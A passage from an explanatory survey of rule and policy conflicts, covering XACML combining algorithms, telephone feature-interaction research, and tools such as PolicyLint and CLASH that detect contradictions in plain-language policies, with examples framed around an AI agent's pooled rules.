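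| Strategy | Permits a request if | 11 p.m. | 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak consensus | at least one policy permits it and none denies it | indeterminate | permit |
| Strong consensus | every policy permits it | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Weak majority | more policies permit it than deny it | tie | permit |
| Strong majority | more than half of all policies permit it | indeterminate | indeterminate |
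| Two-thirds majority | more than two thirds of all policies permit it | deny | deny |

Weak consensus comes closest to what the shop would probably want, since it pays when nobody objects and reports a conflict when somebody does. The strategies that count every policy would suit agents badly. If two out of three policies permit an action, it has a strong majority, but installing an unrelated skill for editing spreadsheets makes that two out of four, and the majority is gone. Counting also gives a publisher who splits one policy into three files three votes. (Votes from judge models, which can misread a policy, raise further problems.)

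XACML lets its users define their own algorithms but provides no language for doing so, so a programmer has to add each new algorithm to every decision point by hand. Li and colleagues designed such a language, PCL, and built it into an existing XACML program. It offers two methods. In the first, the policy writer fills in a table for two policies, much like the one above. The program combines the first two answers, combines the result with the third answer, and so on. It keeps only the result so far, so it can't count votes, and the 2008 version of the language could not express majorities.

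The second method, which they added in 2009, uses counts. If #P, #D, #NA and #IN are the numbers of policies that return each answer, a strong majority for permit is the condition

#P > #D + #NA + #IN

Counts don't record order, so this method can't express first-applicable. Together, the two methods cover all the strategies in the table and the four standard algorithms, except XACML 2.0's deny-overrides for policies, which the researchers deliberately left out because of the problem with errors.

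PCL did not become part of XACML's core. OASIS has published some extra algorithms separately, in *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0*, explaining that they had not seemed important enough to make mandatory. The draft of XACML's successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps the four outcomes and the practice of naming an algorithm in each policy.

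### Choosing the algorithm at run time

An organisation may also want different algorithms for different requests. In *An Attribute-based Authorization Policy Framework with Dynamic Conflict Resolution*, Mohan and Blough describe a patient whose health record falls under his own policy, the hospital's, his insurer's and federal rules. He normally wants deny-overrides, so that a denial under any one of them blocks access. In an emergency he wants permit-overrides, so that permission under any one of them is enough. Under ordinary XACML he would have to rewrite his policy when the emergency began and again when it ended. Mohan and Blough's system instead picks the algorithm for each request based on its circumstances.

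Fatema and Chadwick (2014), in *Resolving Policy Conflicts*, extended the idea to policies with several authors. In their example, a university holds degree certificates and scholarship records. It shows nobody a graduate's certificate without her permission, so her permit has to override the university's deny. Scholarships are published unless the student objects, which means a student's deny has to override the university's permit. A single policy set can't do both, because XACML applies one algorithm to the whole set. The university could split every author's policy by type of record and combine the pieces for each type separately. But this is hard to automate, and splitting the policies also makes it harder to prove compliance with the law.

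In Fatema and Chadwick's system, each author submits an access policy and a list of rules about which combining algorithm to use for which requests. The four kinds of author, in fixed order of precedence, are the legal authority, the issuer of the data, the person the data describes, and the organisation that currently holds it. For each request, a master decision point checks their algorithm rules in that order and uses the first one that matches. It then evaluates all the access policies separately and combines the answers with the selected algorithm. For example, a student embarrassed about a hardship scholarship might forbid its publication. The university's rule for scholarships selects deny-overrides, so the student's denial keeps the award private.

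This adds little time. Fatema and Chadwick estimated 31 milliseconds per decision for the three policies in their example, compared with 23 for one merged policy. The more serious limitation is that policy authors can now disagree about the algorithm, and the system settles that disagreement with another fixed ranking. The student's algorithm rule has no effect wherever the university has one too. The law can also be overridden, even though it ranks highest. If the legal authority has forbidden a disclosure but supplied no algorithm rule for it, the university's rule can select permit-overrides, and a single permit from anyone then defeats the legal prohibition.

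### Is a conflict an error?

Combining algorithms treat disagreement between rules as normal, but many researchers see it as a defect. In network management, Flegkas, Pavlou and colleagues mention early work that compared policy conflicts to software bugs, and warn that the effects of conflicts can be unpredictable. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, observe that XACML never reports a conflict as such, because its algorithms always turn it into some other answer. They suggest that a conflict may indicate badly designed policies, and describe an extended set of outcomes with a separate value for conflict.

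The best argument for this view is that people never find out that their rule has been overridden. If the shop uses permit-overrides, the fraud team's night ban will not stop any refunds for faulty items. The system won't alert the team, which will go on believing that no money leaves the shop after 10 p.m. Firewall administrators have the same problem with shadowed rules, but here the rule's author and the person who made it ineffective may never have met.

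Stepien and Felty, in *Resolving XACML Rule Conflicts using Artificial Intelligence*, argue the opposite with a hospital's rules for nurses:

1. A nurse may read surgery reports.
2. A nurse may not read any document in a patient's home.
3. In an emergency, a nurse may read anything anywhere.

The hospital wants rule 2 to win over rule 1, and rule 3 to win over rule 2. Deny-overrides would keep a nurse from reading a patient's records at home in an emergency. Permit-overrides would let her read surgery reports there at any time. Deleting any of the three rules would lose something the hospital wants. Stepien and Felty also consider it impractical to keep a large policy free of conflicts, because different people keep adding rules. Mohan and Blough similarly argue that a change to one policy can create conflicts that force somebody to rewrite another, and that nobody goes back to a policy they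 once rejected over a conflict that has since disappeared.

Putting the rules in the order 3, 2, 1 and using first-applicable would give the right answers. Stepien and Felty advise against it because the correct order is very hard to find among hundreds of rules, and most of the industry users they had spoken to prohibited first-applicable after bad experiences. They instead rank the facts that the rules mention. An emergency outranks everything, and the location outranks the type of document. But when they add a fourth rule, that nurses may never read psychiatric reports, the ranking still lets a nurse read them in an emergency, and they have to add a special entry to prevent this.

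XACML can handle the example more easily than they suggest. As Li and colleagues point out, policy sets can contain other policy sets, each with its own algorithm. The hospital could combine rules 1 and 2 with deny-overrides, then combine the result with rule 3 using permit-overrides, which gives the right answer in every case. It could also add "except in an emergency" to rule 2 and use deny-overrides throughout. Either fix requires someone who has seen all three rules and knows which should take precedence.

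Conflicts are worth looking for even if nobody intends to delete them, and Stepien and Felty largely agree. They write that detection helps administrators set priorities, because policy authors may not know about each other's policies. They also accept that two rules with identical conditions and opposite effects are a mistake. Leaving a conflict in place is reasonable once somebody has noticed it and chosen the conflict-resolution algorithm with it in mind. For an agent with a system prompt from one company and skills from several others, probably nobody has done this.

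### Conflicts that depend on what the actions mean

Some conflicts never reach the combining algorithm. Moffett and Sloman (1993), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, drew attention to conflicts between the policies that guide the managers of large computer systems. Lupu and Sloman later distinguished two kinds in *Conflict analysis for management policies*. In the first, one rule forbids an action that another permits or requires. A program can recognise this kind from the form of the rules alone. It needs to know that both rules concern the same people and the same action, but not what the action is.

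The second kind of conflict depends on what the actions mean. In Lupu and Sloman's example, two policies allow the same manager to sign cheques and to approve payments. The permissions don't contradict each other, but together they violate separation of duties, a principle that requires two people to be involved so that no one can steal money alone. A program can find this conflict only if somebody has written the principle down as another rule.

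A combining algorithm doesn't help here, because it works on one request at a time. Every policy that applies returns permit when the manager asks to approve a payment, and again when she asks to sign the cheque. The shop would have the same problem if one skill allowed its agent to change the bank account on a customer's profile and another allowed it to pay refunds into that account. The agent could then send a refund to a thief, and deny-overrides wouldn't stop it because no policy would have returned deny.

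### Why permit and deny can't settle two obligations

An XACML policy can attach what XACML calls an obligation to its decision, such as "if you permit this, log the request", and the enforcement point must carry it out. This is narrower than an obligation in the usual sense, because it arises only with a permit or deny decision.

Combining algorithms can lose these duties. In an example from Fatema and Chadwick, the organisation that holds some data wants a log entry whenever someone gains access, and the person the data describes wants an email. Both policies permit a request. Under permit-overrides, the decision point stops at the first permit, so it passes on only one of the two duties. The standard lets it evaluate the policies in any order, and acknowledges that this makes the resulting set of duties non-deterministic. It recommends fixed-order algorithms where that matters, but these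 still lose one of the duties, although which one is predictable.

Fatema and Chadwick's system evaluates all the policies and merges the duties of the policies whose answers match the final one. Li and colleagues' PCL lets whoever writes an algorithm choose whether to keep both policies' duties, the first policy's, or either policy's. PCL never examines what the duties require.

This works for a log entry and an email, which don't interfere with each other. But suppose finance permits small refunds on condition that the shop keeps the chat transcript for seven years, and the privacy team permits them on condition that the shop deletes the transcript when the chat ends. Both policies return permit, so the agent may pay under either deny-overrides or permit-overrides. If the system merges the duties, the enforcement point receives conflicting instructions. If it drops one, the shop pays the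 refund without meeting one team's condition. Neither algorithm resolves this conflict, because the request was only for permission to pay the refund and the policies disagree only about the transcript.

The shop's original rule 2 is harder still to handle, because it requires a refund whether or not the agent asks for permission. Under deny-overrides, the agent may not refund the kettle at 11 p.m. That may be the right choice, but the rules still contradict each other, and the algorithm only determines which one the agent will break. Deny-overrides can't resolve a conflict between two duties when there is no prohibition, such as the orders to reply in Spanish and in Portuguese. The agent is permitted to use both languages, so combining the permits can't determine which one it should use.

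## Why do telephone features that work alone fail together?

Unlike an access-control policy, which only grants or denies requests, a telephone feature such as call forwarding acts by itself whenever a certain kind of call arrives. This makes it more like the shop's duty to refund faulty items than a permission. Telephone engineers had recognised by the early 1980s that such features could disrupt one another, according to *About Feature Interaction*, a reading list on AT&T researcher Pamela Zave's website.

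Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature as "an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose". A feature interaction is a change in one feature's behaviour caused by the presence of another. Zave writes a system with several features as

*B* + *F₁* + *F₂* + *F₃* + …

where *B* is the base system, which for a telephone network means ordinary calls between two people, and each *F* is a feature. The plus sign stands for whatever method the engineers use to combine features, and a different method can produce different interactions from the same features.

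Features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone exchanges. Customers could subscribe to the ones they needed and turn many of them on and off, so the network had to work with almost any combination. All these features changed the same basic service, a live conversation, and had very few signals to do it with. In one of Zave's examples, a traveller uses a credit card calling feature to listen to her voice mail. The voice mail system requires her to press the # key, but the credit card feature ends the call when she presses it. The two people on a call can also have opposite aims, and each may have features that serve their own aims.

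For a long time, experienced designers found such problems by hand. Reiff-Marganiec (2002) explains in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* that this was feasible because there were few features and the company that built the exchange usually wrote them too. By the time he was writing, the manufacturer Lucent was advertising more than 80 features for one exchange, and 80 features make 3,160 pairs.

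### Two examples

*Feature interaction*, a review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), gives the first example. Bob subscribes to call waiting, which plays a tone when a second call comes in and lets him switch to it. He also subscribes to call forwarding on busy, which sends callers to Carol when his line is in use. While he is talking to Dana, Alice calls him. Call waiting requires the network to play the tone, and forwarding requires it to ring Carol's phone. Whichever the network does, the other feature fails, although either would have worked if Bob had subscribed to it alone.

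This conflict is much like the one between the orders to reply in Spanish and in Portuguese. The two telephone features require different responses to the same event, so anyone who compared their descriptions would notice the conflict.

The second example is harder to notice because it involves two subscribers. Alice's phone blocks outgoing calls to numbers on a screening list, and Carol's number is on it. Bob still forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy.

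1. Alice dials Bob's number. The screening feature checks it against the list, doesn't find it and lets the call through.
2. Bob's line is busy, so his forwarding feature redirects the call to Carol.
3. Carol answers, and Alice is talking to somebody her phone was supposed never to reach.

If the network had stopped the call at step 2, Bob's forwarding would have failed instead. Calder and colleagues consider such cases very hard to detect because the features take effect at different stages of the call and in different parts of the network.

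Whether the two features contradict each other depends on the wording of the screening rule. "Never connect Alice to Carol" contradicts Bob's forwarding, but the feature actually implements "Block the call if Alice dials Carol's number," which doesn't, because Alice never dials that number. This rule relies on callers reaching the number they dial, which is no longer guaranteed when calls can be forwarded.

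### Testing the combined system

Many researchers therefore test what the combined system does instead of comparing rules. Let *p₁* be a property that the first feature is supposed to guarantee, and *p₂* one that the second is supposed to guarantee. In the form that Calder and colleagues give, adapted to Zave's notation, the features interact if

*B* + *F₁* ⊨ *p₁*

*B* + *F₂* ⊨ *p₂*

*B* + *F₁* + *F₂* ⊭ *p₁* ∧ *p₂*

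The symbol ⊨ means that every possible run of the system on the left has the property on the right. The first two lines mean that each feature works alone. The third means that some run of the combined system violates *p₁* or *p₂*.

In the screening example, *p₁* is "no call that Alice makes ever connects her to Carol" and *p₂* is "a call to Bob's busy line goes on to Carol". A network with only Alice's screening satisfies *p₁*, and one with only Bob's forwarding satisfies *p₂*. With both features, the three steps above are a run that violates *p₁*.

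The test can also find failures where neither the rules nor their purposes conflict. In Zave's email example, Bob writes to Alice from an anonymous address at a remailer, a service that forwards her replies to his real address. He then goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message with her address still listed as the sender, so the automatic reply goes straight from Bob's real address to Alice, and she learns who he is.

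The remailer's rule is to forward Alice's mail to Bob, and the autoresponder's rule is to tell everyone who writes to him that he is away. Neither rule forbids anything the other requires, so a satisfiability solver would find no situation in which they conflict. Bob could have had both anonymity and a holiday message if the reply had gone back through the remailer. The failure is in what the system actually does, which is only one of several ways to comply with both rules.

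To find the leak, the test needs two things that a comparison of rules can often do without. The first is a model of the base system, because Bob's name leaks through the sender and recipient fields of an email, and neither rule mentions those fields. If the model leaves out the sender field, the analysis misses the leak. But Calder and colleagues warn that a model with too much detail can produce interactions that don't exist in the real system. The second is a description of each feature that makes clear what the feature leaves unchanged, which people rarely think to write down.

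Someone must also state the properties that the combined system should satisfy. If nobody has written "Alice must not learn Bob's address", the system passes the check even if it reveals the address to her. Lupu and Sloman's example of the manager and the cheques posed the same difficulty.

Some methods avoid the second requirement by looking for general signs of trouble, such as a system that gets stuck. Zave describes a feature that waits until two phones are free and then calls both. If Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other, both copies start calling at the same moment when the lines become free. Each finds a phone busy, and both try again later with the same result. This is recognizable as a failure without anyone stating a special property. Calder and colleagues suggest that such general criteria may be better at finding interactions that nobody predicted. These criteria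 would not find the email leak, though, because every message arrives and nothing gets stuck.

### Interactions that people want

Zave complains that most of the literature treats every feature interaction as bad. Many features exist to change what other features do, just as many "generalizations" in firewalls are deliberate exceptions.

Sometimes the same interaction is good for one customer and bad for another. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob, her secretary, is sitting at Carol's desk today, Alice's calls should go to Carol's phone. If instead Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office and Carol is his secretary, Alice's calls should ring in Bob's office, and only calls for Bob should go to Carol. The settings are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell which behaviour is right by analysing the features without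 also knowing why Alice and Bob are forwarding their calls.

*Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* (Cameron and Velthuijsen, 1993) divides the methods for dealing with unwanted interactions into avoidance, detection and resolution, and concludes that all are partial solutions.

### Avoidance: features in a fixed order

One way to avoid unwanted interactions is to restrict how features can affect each other. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave began designing such a system, *Distributed Feature Composition*, in 1996. Each feature is a separate program, called a box. For every call, the network builds a chain from the caller's phone through the caller's boxes, then through the recipient's boxes to the recipient's phone. Every signal travels along this chain, and a box can pass a signal on, change it, stop it or send a new one. When a feature has nothing to do, its box passes everything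 through unchanged. The programmer of one box doesn't need to know which others are in the chain, because somebody else has fixed the order in advance.

Suppose Bob's call waiting box is next to his phone and his forwarding box comes before it. When Alice calls during his conversation with Dana, her call passes through the forwarding box to the call waiting box, which plays the tone. No busy signal goes back, so forwarding does nothing. If a third person calls while Bob has one caller on the line and another on hold, the call waiting box can't take the call and returns a busy signal. The forwarding box receives this signal and sends the caller to Carol. This order makes the two features work together instead of conflicting, without either programmer having to mention the other's feature.

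The wrong order can do harm. Bob may also have call blocking, which plays a ringing sound to unwelcome callers without ringing his phone, and voice mail, which answers calls that he doesn't. If the voice mail box comes first, it handles a blocked call like any other unanswered call, and the unwelcome caller can leave a message. Putting the blocking box first prevents this because the call never reaches the voice mail.

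Zave uses a simpler method of composition to show why engineers would want interactions of this kind. Several features may deal with a busy line, for instance by forwarding the call, retrying it later or offering voice mail. Each has a condition and a priority, and the system applies only the highest-priority feature whose condition holds. A company can therefore add a new feature without changing the old ones. Without priorities, a programmer who added a second feature would have to change the first one's condition from *E₁* to "*E₁* and not *E₂*", and make similar changes for each later addition. When a higher-priority feature applies, the lower-priority one no longer does what its own description requires, but in this case the engineers intended that.

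A fixed order doesn't prevent every failure. Alice's screening box is at her end of the chain, where the call still carries Bob's number. The forwarding box substitutes Carol's number only after the screening has finished. *About Feature Interaction* lists a separate 2004 paper by Zave on features that change addresses. Its approach relies on conventions that all such features have to follow, whoever writes them.

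Jackson and Zave's design has had more practical use than most research on feature interaction. Their colleagues used it to build eleven advanced features in two months for an AT&T internet telephone service, which served 100,000 customers. AT&T also used the design for its internal conference calls, and it became part of a standard for internet telephone software. But a single team built those eleven features and could decide their order. The design needs someone who can set the order of the features, just as a first-match firewall needs someone to set the order of its rules.

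### Detection: checking pairs of features

When engineers can't avoid interactions, they can search for them before the features go into service. They can use a model checker, a program that explores all the states a model can reach and looks for a run that violates a given property. A model checker finds a sequence of events, which the screening example requires, whereas a satisfiability solver finds a single situation.

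The engineers first model the basic call service, then add one feature at a time. They write each property in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Bob's forwarding becomes something like "always, if a call arrives while Bob is busy, Carol's phone eventually rings". They confirm that each feature satisfies its own property alone, then put two features into the model and check both properties again. When a check fails, the model checker prints the steps that led to the violation. An engineer can replay this list, called a witness, to find out what went wrong.

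Checking phone features together is difficult because there are so many states. If each phone can be in ten states, four phones have 10,000 combinations, and the messages travelling between them multiply that figure. The number of properties to check grows as well, because each has to hold for different arrangements of people. Bob might forward his calls to Carol, to the person who is calling him or to his own number. Muffy Calder and Alice Miller faced both problems in *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*. They reduced the models and used symmetry. For example, if Carol and Dana have the same features, a result about one also covers the other. They also wrote scripts to run the checks automatically, and describe the outcome as more extensive than other analyses in the field. According to Reiff-Marganiec, they had fully checked systems of four users with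 two features in an earlier study, whereas most of the research that Calder and colleagues reviewed had examined only selected behaviour.

### What the searches found

Because full analysis takes so much work, many researchers first filter out combinations that can't interact. Reiff-Marganiec reports that a filter by Nakamura and colleagues removed about half of all the scenarios, and that about 42% of the remaining ones led to interactions, or about a fifth of all the scenarios in their sample.

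Such counts need some caution because they can include interactions that don't actually occur. Kawada, Shimokura and Ohta (2006), in *A Detection Method of Feature Interactions for Telecommunication Services*, found many of these in an international benchmark. The models used to identify them did not represent the order in which a real telephone system processes events. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* describes a method that allows for false alarms from the outset. A program marks every spot that could be critical, and people then analyse those spots by hand.

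The researchers also held contests, the first in 1998. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) sets out its rules. Six entrants analysed ten features and then two more, which they received only after submitting their first results. Calder and colleagues write that the contests turned up unexpected interactions. Most of the published case studies they reviewed had only confirmed interactions that researchers already knew about, so those studies are weak evidence that the methods can find new ones.

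### Can three features fail when every pair works?

Checking features in pairs is enough only if every failure can be caused by two features alone. If some failures require three, there are many more combinations to check, because 80 features form 3,160 pairs but 82,160 groups of three. The organisers of the Second Feature Interaction Contest in 2000 encouraged entrants to look for three-way interactions, and the participants disagreed about whether there were any that couldn't be reduced to an interaction between two features.

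Kawauchi and Ohta (2004), in *An Algorithm for Detecting 3-Way Feature Interactions*, presented what they believed to be the first method for detecting three-way interactions. The method is heuristic, so it may miss some. An earlier account, *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence and a Detection System*, gives results for 120 combinations drawn from 12 services. The method found 82 three-way interactions in 42 of them.

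However, Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini prove in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection* that every three-way interaction in their framework contains a two-way one. They treat a feature as a condition and a list of actions that change facts about the system, such as whether a door is open. Two features interact if some state meets both conditions and either one feature prevents the other from running, or running them in different orders gives incompatible results.

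Suppose three features interact. If one of them can't run after another has, those two interact. If it gets stuck only after both of the others have run, it interacts with the later of the two, which must have blocked it. Otherwise, all three can run in every order, but two orders give incompatible results. Some fact must then be true after one order and false after the other, so one feature must make it true and another must make it false. Those two conflict even without the third.

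In one example, a metro train has three features. One raises an alarm when it detects smoke, another applies the emergency brake when the alarm sounds, and a third disables the brake in tunnels, where a train on fire must not stop. The brake and tunnel features conflict whenever the alarm is on in a tunnel, whatever set it off. A pairwise check that includes this state therefore finds the conflict, even though a tunnel fire appears to need all three features to cause trouble.

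Fantechi and colleagues describe several limits to the proof. Two features may fit into a computer's memory when three do not. Some programs contain lines that run only if a customer has chosen three particular features, and an error in those lines can't appear with any two. Three actions can also be incompatible together even though any two of them are compatible. Fantechi and colleagues know of no such case from the contest, but the shop's first three rules clash in this way over an expensive faulty item. So the proof justifies checking only pairs for one kind of program, but not for policies that consist of requirements and prohibitions. It is also hard to compare with Kawauchi and Ohta's 82 cases because, as Fantechi and colleagues point out, researchers haven't agreed on what a three-way interaction is.

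### Resolution: a manager that acts during the call

Some interactions will get past every check, and the network then has to deal with them while people are on the phone. Dave Marples and Evan Magill developed a feature manager for this, a program that sits between the features and the telephone hardware and handles all the messages between them. Their method needs no description of the features. As Reiff-Marganiec explains it, the manager works by trial and error on copies:

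1. When an event occurs, such as Alice's call to Bob's busy phone, the manager saves the state of every feature and sends the event to all of them.
2. It collects their responses. If at most one feature responds, there is no conflict at this step. If call waiting responds with a tone and forwarding responds by redirecting the call, the manager has detected an interaction.
3. It feeds the first response back to copies of the features, to find out whether any of them react to it, and continues until no more responses come. This gives one possible course for the call.
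4. It returns the features to their saved state and does the same with the next response. Eventually it has a tree of all the possible courses.
5. Someone or something chooses a branch, and only then does the manager send the messages to the hardware.

In Marples and Magill's system, a human operator made the choice the first time an interaction occurred, and the manager looked up that choice in a database after that. Reiff-Marganiec automated the operator's choice. His program removes duplicate branches, prefers branches that satisfy the most features, applies priorities and uses further rules to discard undesirable sequences of messages. He also extended the method from a single exchange, such as one in an office building, to networks where several exchanges control a call.

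The manager can detect interactions between features whose designs are undisclosed, but it misses some. Sometimes one feature hides an event from another, so the second feature doesn't respond and the manager has no response to detect. The manager also has to be able to undo the responses it tries out, so the features must not affect anything outside the system during the trial. That condition is reasonable for call signals but not for an agent's refunds or emails.

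Choosing a good resolution is also a problem, because messages alone reveal little about what the subscribers wanted. Many run-time methods just end the call. Calder and colleagues partly defend this, since a single call costs little and a cleverer solution might confuse people. Systems that choose a combining algorithm for each request, like Fatema and Chadwick's, avoid this difficulty only because policy authors supplied the rules for choosing in advance.

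### Vendors who keep their designs to themselves

Governments then opened telephone networks to competition, and companies that didn't own the networks began to write features for them. Calder and colleagues expected this to bring many more services, some nearly identical, from firms rushing to market. These firms would keep the details of their products private, and nobody would be able to keep an up-to-date list of the services in use.

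Most of the earlier methods cannot work under those conditions. A model checker needs models of both features, and setting a fixed order requires knowing what each feature does. A company can still use these methods on its own products. For features from different companies, the review concludes that the only methods left are run-time methods that don't need detailed knowledge of the features. It also finds that methods with advance knowledge choose the best resolutions, but competition had made that knowledge unavailable.

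Calder and colleagues hoped that features would in future exchange some information directly. Researchers had already built systems in which features negotiate. In one, each feature scores every possible outcome from 0 to 100, adjusts its scores in response to the others' as the call proceeds, and accepts the outcome with the highest score. For this to work across companies, the companies would have to agree on what the features disclose. The features would need a shared description of what their messages mean as well as a common format, because two features can exchange correctly formatted messages and still misinterpret them. The review calls such a description complex and hard to achieve.

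The review first says that a decade of research had not solved the problem: "we have failed thus far". Few working networks used the run-time methods, and formal methods had not produced a clear solution. The review then argues that this verdict is too simple, because researchers now understood the problem much better. They had learned that a new feature usually changes what the existing system does rather than only adding to it, so engineers may have to recheck what they had established about the old features each time they add one. When the shop's rules are simply pooled, by contrast, an extra rule can never cancel an earlier one. AT&T's internet telephone service, launched after the review appeared, is a better result than any the review describes, but it does not show that the approach works for features from rival companies.

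According to the review, the question of who is responsible when two companies' features fail together had to come before further technical work. If Alice bought her screening from one company and Bob bought his forwarding from another, each company can show that its product works on its own. The review lists the service providers, software vendors, network operator and customers as candidates, and predicts that social, commercial and possibly legal forces will decide among them.

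## Can contradictions be found by comparing rules written in plain language?

Testing a combined telephone system requires a model of that system, and a similar model is hard to build for an agent whose behaviour comes from a language model. Comparing the written rules seems easier. Firewall tools compare rules in milliseconds, but each firewall rule is a separate line with its scope in five fields. For rules in prose, a tool has to extract the rules from the text and recover the scope of each one. It then has to narrow the possible pairs to a manageable number and judge whether the remaining pairs conflict.

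### An early attempt on privacy policies

*PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that turns each statement about data in a company's privacy policy into four fields: who acts, what they do, with which data, and who receives it. "We share personal information with advertisers" becomes (we, share, personal information, advertisers). The tool reports a candidate contradiction when one statement affirms a practice, another denies it, and their fields overlap. This is similar to comparing firewall rules, except that the fields contain words instead of number ranges.

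Rules written in plain language are hard to compare because a broad term doesn't show which narrower terms it covers. One recipe app's policy states that the company does not collect personally identifiable information, and later that it may collect the user's email address. The app's developer did not count an email address as personal information, so the two sentences were consistent in the developer's own vocabulary. A program can find the conflict only if it has data showing that an email address is personal information. PolicyLint extracts such relations from phrases in thousands of policies, such as "demographic information, such as your age and gender", and arranges them into a hierarchy of broader and narrower terms.

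PolicyLint, a tool that analyzes each sentence out of context, found candidate logical contradictions in 14.2% of 11,430 app policies. Andow and colleagues reviewed 510 candidates by hand and concluded that many pointed to misleading or otherwise problematic policies. Several companies corrected their policies after the researchers contacted them.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests PolicyLint on the policies of ten popular apps. The tool reported five contradictions, all in the policy of the shopping app Shein, and the researchers judged all five to be false positives. One flagged policy in ten is about what the 2019 rate would predict, so this small test doesn't show that the tool has become worse. But PolicyLint missed all 18 true contradictions that two general-purpose language models, GPT-5.2 and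 Gemini 2.5 Pro, found in the same policies. In one of these, TikTok's policy rules out sharing data for a certain kind of targeted advertising, but a long sentence elsewhere allows sharing for a list of purposes that includes advertising.

The language models also raised many false alarms. Aryal and colleagues tested each model with a simple prompt and a detailed one, and only 9.1% to 26.3% of the contradictions reported by each combination of model and prompt were true. One false alarm arose because WhatsApp's policy names an Irish company as the service provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions. The detailed prompt, which defined a contradiction precisely, raised GPT-5.2's precision from 9.1% to 26.3% and Gemini's from 17.1% to 25.0%. The best combination found only seven true contradictions, and 15 of the 18 were found by only one combination,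 so there may well be others that all four missed.

### Where the scope of a rule is written

The scope of a rule written in prose can depend on the surrounding text, as when a heading limited the shop's refund ban to the holiday season. Sami and colleagues give the example "The supervisor shall approve all requests", which could be about leave, overtime or purchases. The document's title or the previous paragraph settles which kind of request is meant, and the next sentence may add an exception. A tool that extracts only the sentence loses this context.

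One solution is to record each rule's scope in fields. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) used three language models to split the policies of 123 companies into short statements and label each with the party that acts, the stage of data handling, the conditions and any limiting phrases. A program can then use these labels to discard many pairs. For example, it never compares a promise about what the company does with a statement about what a third party does. Huang and colleagues similarly give each instruction in a skill a type and an activation scope, and use both to decide which pairs to examine.

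Fields can record only the distinctions that their designer thought of, and Brackin's fields didn't include one for the product a statement covers. The models that judged the pairs were told not to treat statements about different products as contradictory, but they still confirmed some pairs as contradictions when one statement was a promise about a single product and the other was a general statement with no stated limits. They may have been right, because the policies didn't make clear whether the general statement covered that product. No tool can determine the scope in such cases, because the policy's author never decided it.

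CLASH, the tool that Sami and colleagues built, describes a clause's scope in a sentence instead of in fields, because a sentence can express conditions for which nobody has created a field. A language model reads a summary of the document, the clause, and the two clauses on either side of it, then writes a line such as "Establishes supervisor approval requirement for vacation leave requests", which CLASH puts in front of the clause. When the researchers also added explicit labels for topic, population and role, the search for conflicting clauses became slightly worse.

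### Narrowing 1.5 million pairs

Sami and colleagues tested CLASH on 100 policy documents from a local government, which together contain 1,755 clauses and therefore 1,539,135 pairs. If a model wrongly flagged just one pair in a thousand, somebody would have to read about 1,500 false alarms. CLASH reduces the number of pairs in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each clause, with its added sentence, into a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each clause, CLASH retrieves the 50 most similar ones.
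2. A language model writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original. If the original forbids employees to schedule leave in their final two weeks, the imaginary clause permits it. CLASH uses this to rank the 50 clauses again and keeps the best 25, which leaves about 31,000 different pairs for the whole collection.
3. A small, cheap model screens these pairs and keeps any that could plausibly be contradictions. This leaves 490.

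The second step addresses a weakness of searching by meaning, which finds clauses on the same topic whether they agree or disagree. If *c* is the original clause, *h* the imaginary one and *x* a retrieved clause, the new score is

½ cos(*c*, *x*) + ½ cos(*h*, *x*)

where cos measures how similar two lists of numbers are. A clause therefore scores well if it resembles both the original and the imagined contradiction.

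How much each technique helped depended on the documents. In 43 human resources regulations and policies from the University of South Florida, the added sentence raised the share of known contradictions that appeared in the search's top 20 results from 74% to 98%. In the local government's policies, the added sentence raised that share only from 80% to 81%, while the imaginary clause raised it to 88%.

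Narrowing also discards real contradictions. CLASH lost eight of the local government's 100 known contradictions before the final step. Brackin's pipeline started with 95,585 pairs, each matching a promise with a practice, and filtered them down to 293. A panel of three language models then confirmed 32 contradictions. In a later run with different models, Brackin removed the requirement that the two statements resemble each other. The panel confirmed the less similar pairs about as often as the others, and the share of companies with at least one confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%. Brackin has not had human experts check the panel's verdicts, so nobody knows how many of the confirmed contradictions are real.

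Comparing pairs does have an advantage for agents whose skills change from task to task, because a contradiction between two pooled rules remains whatever else someone installs. Twenty skills therefore require checking only 190 pairs instead of every combination. Checking pairs misses contradictions that need three rules, like the shop's clash between manager approval, mandatory refunds and access to customer records. CLASH doesn't look for these, and checking every group of three among 1,755 clauses would mean about 900 million checks.

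### Judging a pair in context

In CLASH's final step, a stronger language model called the verifier examines the remaining pairs one at a time. It reads each clause together with the five clauses before and after it, because many policies state a general rule in one sentence and its exception in the next. The table shows how this affected GPT-5.1's results on the local government's policies, which contained 100 known contradictions.

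| What GPT-5.1 reads | Contradictions found | False alarms | Contradictions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two clauses alone | 81 | 29 | 19 |
| The clauses with surrounding text | 76 | 5 | 24 |

Using the surrounding text removed most of the false alarms, but also five real contradictions. The verifier rejected 16 of the 24 contradictions that were missed, usually because it classified the two clauses as governing different situations. Working out which situations each clause covers therefore remains the main difficulty, even at this last step.

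Context did help with the university's rules, many of which have parallel versions for faculty and staff. About a fifth of the pairs that reached the verifier matched a rule for one such group with a rule for another, but almost none of its false alarms came from these pairs. Letting a verifier search for more text made the results worse. According to Sami and colleagues, this was partly because it found unrelated material and used it to explain the conflict away.

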